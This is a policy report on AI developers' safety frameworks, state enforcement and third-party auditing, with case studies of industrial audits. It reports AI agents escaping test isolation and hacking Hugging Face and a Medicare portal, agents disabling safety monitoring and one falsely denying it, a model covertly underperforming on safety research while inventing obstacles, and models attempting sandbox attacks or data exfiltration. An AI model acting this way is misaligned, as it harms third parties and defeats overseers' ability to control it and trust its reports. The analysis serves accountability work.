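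According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model called Astra. By the end of the month, its testers had several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws in the process.

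Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

The results don't settle the matter by themselves, because someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be. OpenAI seems to have decided cautiously. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it applied stricter controls while it was still unsure. From 7 August it monitored all use of Astra with tools, not only training and evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about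 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

The framework requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" before release. OpenAI took this to cover both misuse by criminals and attacks the model carries out on its own. To guard against misuse, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added automatic filters and initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In tests designed to trick the models into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

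To test the second danger, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. According to its system card (OpenAI, 2026), Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, and OpenAI released it in September after judging its safeguards sufficient.

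The definition and the tests are fairly specific, but the standard for release is not. Astra still helped with 8.5% of the trick requests. That may be acceptable, since the requests were chosen to be difficult and filters and monitors might stop many of them. But nobody outside the company can say whether a refusal rate of 85% would have been too low, or what result would have made OpenAI wait longer.

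### How published plans score

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, found much the same weakness across the industry. In December 2025 they assessed the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on every criterion and included the passages that justified each score.

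Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, so a lack of known methods doesn't fully explain the low scores. The gap was largest in governance, where the best practices together would have scored 75% but the median was 20%. Appointing a senior risk officer requires no scientific breakthrough, but the median score for having one was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

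Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks they hadn't already thought of, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. A company could, for example, set a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its models contribute to 1,000 deaths. Companies mostly wrote of "severe" harm or "acceptable" risk instead, which makes it hard to tell whether their thresholds are strict enough. For models that escape control, they tended to list research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use.

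Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored what companies wrote, not the quality of the commitments or whether companies kept them. A careful company with a thin document would score badly. The scoring also required judgment. The benchmark came from an earlier paper by some of the same people, who think AI companies should manage risk like older hazardous industries. Someone who disagreed could reasonably choose other criteria or weights. But the missing tolerances and vague wording would be a problem under almost any scheme meant to let outsiders check a promise.

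### What companies have changed since

Anthropic, which had the highest score, has since withdrawn one of its best-known promises. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, matched capability levels with safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

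Anthropic (2026) said that revising its policy would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. It also separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks Anthropic takes, but Anthropic no longer promises to stop.

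OpenAI had loosened its framework before the study. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but in April 2025 it said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar, as Fortune (2025) reported. If several companies adopt an exception for rivals' releases, the least careful of them can set the standard for the rest. OpenAI also stopped tracking manipulation as a risk under the framework, handling it through its terms of service instead. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

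OpenAI's latest changes followed a failure in 2026, when agents running one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its research systems and said in August that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of that framework dated back to 2023. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases and reviews at each stage from research to release, but the company doesn't seem to have published the rewritten framework yet.

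It isn't always obvious which of a developer's documents the law covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets SB 53 and the European code, while its Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its frontier AI framework, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary document may not be enforceable under that provision. The developer could still face a case for misleading the public if it said it was keeping the promise when it wasn't.

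### Flexible plans or minimum standards

Supporters of flexibility can point to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's older controls focused on the uses of models that it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every test that involved tools. If a legislature had written those priorities into law in 2023, OpenAI might have had to keep spending effort on them while it dealt with a different problem. Fixed tests also go out of date. Once Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench, a law that required a certain score on it could no longer have distinguished between the strongest models. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is this uncertain.

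Companies also have a reason to write less if the law makes every detail of a safety plan binding. A plan that explains what engineers worry about may be more useful than one from which lawyers have removed anything a prosecutor could use.

Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise to pause is close to an argument for regulation. If a company can't stop because its rivals would carry on, a voluntary promise to stop will probably fail when it is most needed. A rule that applied to all of them would remove much of that excuse, although developers in countries without the rule would still have an advantage.

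A law could set minimum standards for safety plans without fixing technical thresholds. It could require each developer to state its risk tolerance in numbers, specify its safeguards before a model reaches the relevant threshold, and announce any loosening of the plan in advance, with an executive's signature. Engineers would still choose the tests, and auditors would have definite requirements to check. A developer could still choose a reckless risk tolerance, but it would have to publish it.

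The office that administers New York's RAISE Act can make rules to implement it, and can consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks or publish more information. The office would probably need a new law to reject a framework because the risk is too high.

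## Whether AI developers have followed their own plans

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks. It doesn't seem to have fined anyone yet, although within six weeks a watchdog had accused OpenAI of a violation. In November the state sued OpenAI under older laws over a hack that the company's AI agents had carried out by themselves.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

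OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which it had never done for a model before. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level and applied the rating as a precaution.

The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model. According to the company's *Cyber Safety* page for software developers, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to divert suspicious traffic to a less capable model. Both measures protect against people who misuse the model. The dispute is about whether OpenAI also had to apply the framework's safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging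 safety research or hiding its true capabilities.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that made the accusation, argued that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require extra safeguards and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's response that it had to apply the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

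Even if OpenAI reads the clause correctly, it still has to show that the model lacked this autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI was also unsure about the newer model's hacking ability and assumed the worse case there, but it avoided a safeguard by assuming that the model lacked autonomy.

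OpenAI could easily have avoided the argument. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes a justification, so OpenAI could have added a sentence to clarify the meaning. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. But a company that can change a clause this easily has little reason to break it on purpose, so careless drafting seems the more likely explanation.

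The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding on the release seems to have followed. Nobody therefore knows whether an unclear safety plan would be read in the developer's favor. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and doing the same with safety plans would make vague drafting risky for developers. If courts instead accepted any reasonable reading that the developer put forward, vague drafting would be the safest course.

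### The Hugging Face attack

The incident that led to California's lawsuit began during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products. Hundreds of agents escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any person directing them to. They ran mostly on an unreleased research model and partly on GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and reports that the agents downloaded four private collections of code.

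Hugging Face itself detected and contained the attack. It reported the intrusion to the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and announced it publicly on 16 July. It didn't yet know who was responsible, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. OpenAI identified itself as the source on 21 July.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. But according to California's complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned of the problem only when Hugging Face informed it. In both accounts, OpenAI took several days after the attack to realise that its own models were responsible.

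OpenAI released the details in stages. About a week after its first statement, OpenAI added seven bullet points to the statement, alongside a 23-page report from Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). In the update, OpenAI promised to take the results of its review to two safety committees under the Preparedness Framework. The full account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came out on 26 August with a technical report and a separate review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

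According to the technical report, one of OpenAI's teams noticed in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, that models under test were reaching the open internet. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

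This makes it hard to say whether OpenAI "knew". Some of its employees knew about the escapes, but the company didn't stop the tests and apparently didn't know about the attack while it was happening. Boeing was in a similar position when a few of its staff had seen the simulator result but the people who needed it had not. A declaration from a senior executive in June that the test environment was secure might have been sincere.

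### What OpenAI's plan had promised

It is less clear that OpenAI broke its published plan. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards before release for models rated High, and during development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI didn't rate any model Critical until September, so it could argue that the framework allowed it to test these models in July without its usual safeguards.

If so, the plan was inadequate, which is a different fault from not following it. OpenAI also found that a better plan had been feasible. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info* quotes the company's estimate that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An outside auditor who checked only whether OpenAI followed its framework might have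 passed the company in June.

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack either. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident below the law's threshold. The attack injured nobody, and the theft of some code from one company falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

OpenAI then asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had originally opposed. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Because the proposal covers behaviour that could do this, even if it doesn't, it might have applied to the escapes in May, before anyone outside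 OpenAI was harmed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed the stricter SB 1047 in the first place.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face had its own alarms, but the Australian government seems to have had no such warning in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained access to a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

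How badly this reflects on OpenAI depends on when it learned of the breach. If it found the breach only while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack, much of the delay came from not knowing. If someone there knew in June, OpenAI kept it from the victim for about three months. In either case, Australia depended on OpenAI to find and report the breach.

The reporting deadlines in the state laws wouldn't have helped. They apply only to critical safety incidents, and this incident would probably have fallen below the threshold for the same reasons as the attack on Hugging Face. The reports also go to state officials, and the laws don't give an affected foreign government a right to hear from the developer.

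### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into incidents caused by the company's models. OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to continuing to work with his office.

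The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The first of its two claims is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

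The second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that such tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society.

Neither claim is brought under SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support the first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. But the two older laws suit the facts better because they don't require a catastrophe and they let a judge order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 relies mainly on fines.

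The state wants such an order, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and any profits the court traces to the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted every person who saw a misleading statement. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its testing would probably matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

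OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but the state says it can't tell because OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all of them. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, but the public has probably seen details of only a minority of the incidents.

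OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

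OpenAI also has a reasonable complaint that the case could discourage disclosure. The state's case draws on the company's own publications, including its admission in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts that a firm will confess only if doing so leaves it better off than staying silent, so a developer watching this case may decide to publish less. But the state also objects to what OpenAI withheld, and a company can't expect credit for openness about the incidents it chose to describe if it won't provide details of the rest.

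### Florida's request for outside oversight

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. By November, at least eight states were suing the company over harm from its chatbot.

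Florida later asked the court for an injunction that would require outside oversight of OpenAI. This would go further than SB 53, which lets developers decide whether to use outside assessors. It could also take effect before the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, but it would bind only OpenAI. Florida's original case was about a consumer product, not a frontier framework, so a judge might hesitate to use it to supervise how OpenAI develops its models.

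### A model that did worse work on safety

A developer can miss some failures even when it is looking for them. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its own model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with some safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks and varied the stated purpose. The model did worse when they described the work as safety research, and it didn't tell them so. It completed about 10% of the graded items, compared with about 16% when they described the work as improving AI capabilities.

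OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed this. The company didn't find the exact cause, but it associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. It thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap, so testing it would have given no warning.

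This wasn't necessarily a breach of any plan, but it matters because a developer that uses models to help with its safety research could report the results honestly and still be wrong. It also resembles the risk in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, since the disputed safeguards are meant partly to prevent sabotage of safety research. There is no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex behaved this way, but OpenAI's finding makes it harder to dismiss those safeguards as a formality.

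In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

### Other developers

OpenAI is right that it isn't alone, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes from testing within days of the Hugging Face announcement. Either the two companies already knew about the escapes and hadn't told the public, or they hadn't looked for any until then and needed only a few days to find them.

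Later incidents involved Anthropic's models in the outside world. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups brought against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, lists a false tip to Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder and a case in which Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The groups say developers were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, and eventually thousands of incidents in which their models acted without human control. These are allegations by plaintiffs seeking a court order, and nobody has published a list that would let outsiders check the numbers. According to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026), Bonta has said his office is "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

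The evidence about Chinese developers is weaker. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that Cohere, a Canadian competitor, said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test.

Other companies had also failed to keep promises about safety documents before any state law applied. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until about three weeks later, although it had promised governments that it would report publicly on its models. Google said the first release was experimental, but 60 British politicians later accused it of breaking its commitments. The Midas Project noticed that Elon Musk's company xAI had missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework, which xAI published in August.

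### Who found each failure

| Case | Who found it | What kind of failure it was |
|---|---|---|
| Late documents from Google and xAI, 2025 | Outsiders, who could see that they were missing | Visible to everyone |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, February 2026 | The Midas Project, from OpenAI's published documents | Ambiguous plan |
| Escapes from OpenAI's test environment, May 2026 | An OpenAI team | Known to some staff, undisclosed until August |
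| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Probably OpenAI | Undisclosed to Australia until September; OpenAI may not have known at first |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Unknown to OpenAI for several days |
| Worse safety research by GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI staff | Unknown to OpenAI until staff noticed; its monitors mostly missed it |

Outsiders found a failure when they could read about it in a public document or when it set off alarms on their own systems. SB 53 helps expose failures of the first kind because it requires developers to publish plans, which groups such as the Midas Project can compare with the developers' conduct. It did little to expose the other failures. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that OpenAI's report on Hugging Face was a better argument against self-monitoring than any his group could make. His group is one of the four suing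 the developers, but the table partly supports his view.

The table can't show which developer is most careless. OpenAI appears in it most often, but it has also published long accounts of its failures and commissioned an outside review. Toffel and Short found that chemical plants that reported their own violations became safer afterwards, and something similar could be true of AI companies. A rival that has reported no escapes may have better controls or may not have searched its records.

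## Auditors chosen and paid by the firm they audit

Outside auditors can catch failures that developers miss or keep quiet about, but a firm that hires its own auditor can usually replace it too. An auditor who reports a serious violation may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Because auditors know their fees come from the client, they have a reason to go easy on it even without a bribe or a threat.

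Auditors also have a reason to be honest, because their signature loses its value if people stop trusting it. This incentive is strongest when the client needs to convince someone sceptical, such as a lender. If the law requires only a signed report and the regulator rarely questions it, the client can hire the cheapest lenient auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

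### What honesty costs the auditor

Take an invented auditor who discovers that a client has broken its safety plan. If he reports it, there is a 50% chance that he will lose the client, which is worth $300,000 to him in future fees. Honesty therefore costs him $150,000 on average. A false report costs him nothing unless someone checks it, so the regulator introduces back-checks, in which a second, independent team repeats a sample of inspections. If a back-check exposes a false report, the auditor loses $1 million in fines and other business. Honesty pays if

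b × $1,000,000 ≥ 0.5 × $300,000

where b is the chance of a back-check. The regulator therefore has to back-check at least 15% of reports.

That assumes the second team always spots a false report. If it spots only half of them, the back-check rate has to be 30%. If the client also buys $1 million of consulting from the auditor and would withdraw that too, honesty costs the auditor $650,000 on average and the rate rises to 65%. If the regulator chooses the auditor and the client can't dismiss him, honesty costs him nothing and even occasional back-checks should be enough, unless the client pays him secretly.

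### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

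The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports and close plants that broke the rules.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and her colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as $200. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator barely looked at the reports, and industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that nobody acted on them.

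Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Plants under the new rules had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, regardless of the findings. Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. These colleges audited a different class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors for clients.

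In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. They ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

To compare the two systems, the researchers also sent the colleges to check a sample of plants under the old rules near the end of the second year. The auditors at those plants didn't expect these checks. The table compares the auditors' readings with those from the back-checks. Particulates are the dust and soot from a plant's boiler.

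| | Old rules: auditors | Old rules: back-checks | New rules: auditors | New rules: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Particulates: readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. They also put most particulate readings just below it, low enough for the plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The back-checks did not find this clustering. They would have if the plants had really been controlling their pollution only as much as the law required.

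The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the colleges found.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports under the two. The same firms reported more violations at plants under the new rules, which means the improvement didn't come only from attracting better auditors. The result also counts against the view that auditors get too close to their clients to be impartial whatever the incentives, because these firms' reports changed when the incentives did.

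### Cleaner water, mostly from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Plants under the new rules emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest fifth of plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. How the regulator responded to violations probably explains this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. An accurate report was therefore a serious threat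 only to the worst polluters.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect by almost half. The researchers thought those readings were genuine, because the plants had records of violations and their other samples were also bad.

The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They call these estimates tentative, and the cost leaves out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution. Still, the estimated benefits are more than five times the costs, so the reform could have been worthwhile even if the estimates were fairly inaccurate.

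### What came as a package

The experiment can't show whether random assignment, pooled fees, back-checks or accuracy bonuses mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if they had recently had a surprise back-check at one. This suggests that back-checks matter even when the client picks the auditor.

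Higher fees alone probably wouldn't have worked. The researchers estimated that auditors received about $420 more per audit than under the old rules, but that doing the work properly cost about $520 more. An auditor whom nobody checked would therefore have made more money by continuing to invent the readings.

The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors or plants might have learned to bribe the back-checkers. And since the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, the experiment can't show how plants would react to a levy that made them pay for auditors they hadn't chosen.

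### Brumadinho: the auditor who moved the minimum

Many of Gujarat's auditors apparently didn't take the measurements, but the auditors of a dam at a Brazilian iron-ore mine did the analysis, found a problem and certified the dam anyway. The mining company Vale used the dam, near the town of Brumadinho, to hold tailings, the wet waste left after processing ore. It collapsed on 25 January 2019, and the waste killed 272 people, counting two unborn babies.

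Twice a year, Brazilian mining companies must submit a declaration from a specialised auditor that each of their dams is stable, and they must stop operating any dam that lacks one. Vale hired the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, and the subsidiary declared Vale's dam at Brumadinho stable in June and September 2018.

The auditors had calculated the dam's safety factor, which is its strength divided by the forces pushing it towards failure. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of collapse, so engineers require a margin above that. *Was the Brumadinho dam failure caused by a "normalisation of deviance"?* (Müller-Hoff, 2020) describes the findings of an inquiry commissioned by Vale's board. The dam's factor was below the internationally recognised minimum, and still was when TÜV SÜD re-examined it in 2018. TÜV SÜD then used a lower minimum, which the dam could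 meet. It cited a scientific article in support, but the inquiry found that the article was never meant to set minimum factors. Müller-Hoff is a lawyer at ECCHR, a human-rights group that supports a criminal complaint over the disaster, but the findings come from Vale's own inquiry.

The inquiry also found that TÜV SÜD had accepted a considerably larger consulting contract from Vale around the time of the audit. It warned that auditors might compromise their judgment to keep Vale's consulting business. The claimants say internal messages from May 2018 show staff worrying about this, according to TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*. Brazilian prosecutors allege that TÜV SÜD's staff knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale.

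TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. It says the dam was stable when it issued the declarations, that they complied with Brazilian law and technical standards, and that government inspectors found no safety problem in November 2018. It also says nobody has conclusively shown that its certificate caused the collapse. The claimants reply that if TÜV SÜD had refused to sign, Vale would have had to restrict operations, and people downstream would have had a warning.

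In 2016 experts disagreed about which method to use to assess the dam. One method indicated an imminent risk of failure, while another indicated that the dam was stable. A separate panel, appointed by Vale's legal advisers, reported that the dam gave no warning before it failed (Engineering News, *Vale dam disaster partially caused by excess water, panel report says*). But the panel's chairman said that Vale and the consultants who inspected the dam clearly knew about the excess water in it (Insurance Journal, *Vale Says Mine Collapse in Brazil Partially Linked to High Water Level*, 2019). TÜV SÜD seems to have known about the dam's weakness and decided that it was acceptable. A conflict of interest can do a lot of damage when experts disagree about the method, because an auditor who wants to keep the client can choose the lenient one and sincerely believe in it.

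Almost eight years later, no court seems to have decided whether TÜV SÜD is liable. In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are claiming more than €600 million under Brazilian law. The court began hearing TÜV SÜD's engineers on 2 December 2026, and Último Segundo expects a decision next year (*Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho*, 2026). A Brazilian court has barred the company from issuing new reports in the country.

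The criminal cases are also unfinished. Hearings in the Brazilian trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began in February 2026. In April a higher court allowed the case against Vale's former chief executive to resume, according to Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026). German prosecutors have investigated a TÜV SÜD manager for suspected negligent homicide since 2019 but haven't charged him, and ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* warns that the time limit expires in January 2029.

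In 2023, Vale paid $56 million to settle a case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused it of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates. Vale settled without admitting or denying the charges, as Claims Journal's *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million Over U.S. Regulator Dam Safety* (2023) reported.

### PIP: the purchase records nobody compared

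TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified breast implants made by the French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). It was a "notified body", a private firm that European governments authorise to certify medical devices. PIP asked it to assess PIP's quality system and, from 2004, also to examine the implant's design file. TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times.

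From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with an unapproved, industrial-grade silicone gel. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. Health authorities in several countries advised women to have the implants removed because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation.

TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that its job was to check PIP's procedures, not to test the implants. But the evidence was also in PIP's purchasing records, as the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, describes in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). PIP's purchases of the approved gel fell sharply from 2002, and it bought none in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but didn't falsify the figures for the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department between 2004 and 2009 without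 noticing the discrepancy.

The auditors would have exposed the fraud if they had simply asked the only approved supplier how much gel it had delivered, or visited without warning. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Volkswagen was likewise able to prepare for its emissions tests.

TÜV Rheinland told the court that the comparison would have been much harder than it sounds. PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant, so the auditors would have had to separate the purchases, allow for existing stocks and work out how much gel each product needed. TÜV Rheinland argued that they had no reason to do this without signs of trouble, and that the implants ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' until late 2009. It called the fraud "undetectable", according to Medical Xpress (2018), and French criminal courts recognised the company as one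 of PIP's victims. This defence is reasonable for most of the records, but it is hard to see how a year without any purchases of the main ingredient could have seemed normal.

French courts have repeatedly disagreed about the certifier's liability:

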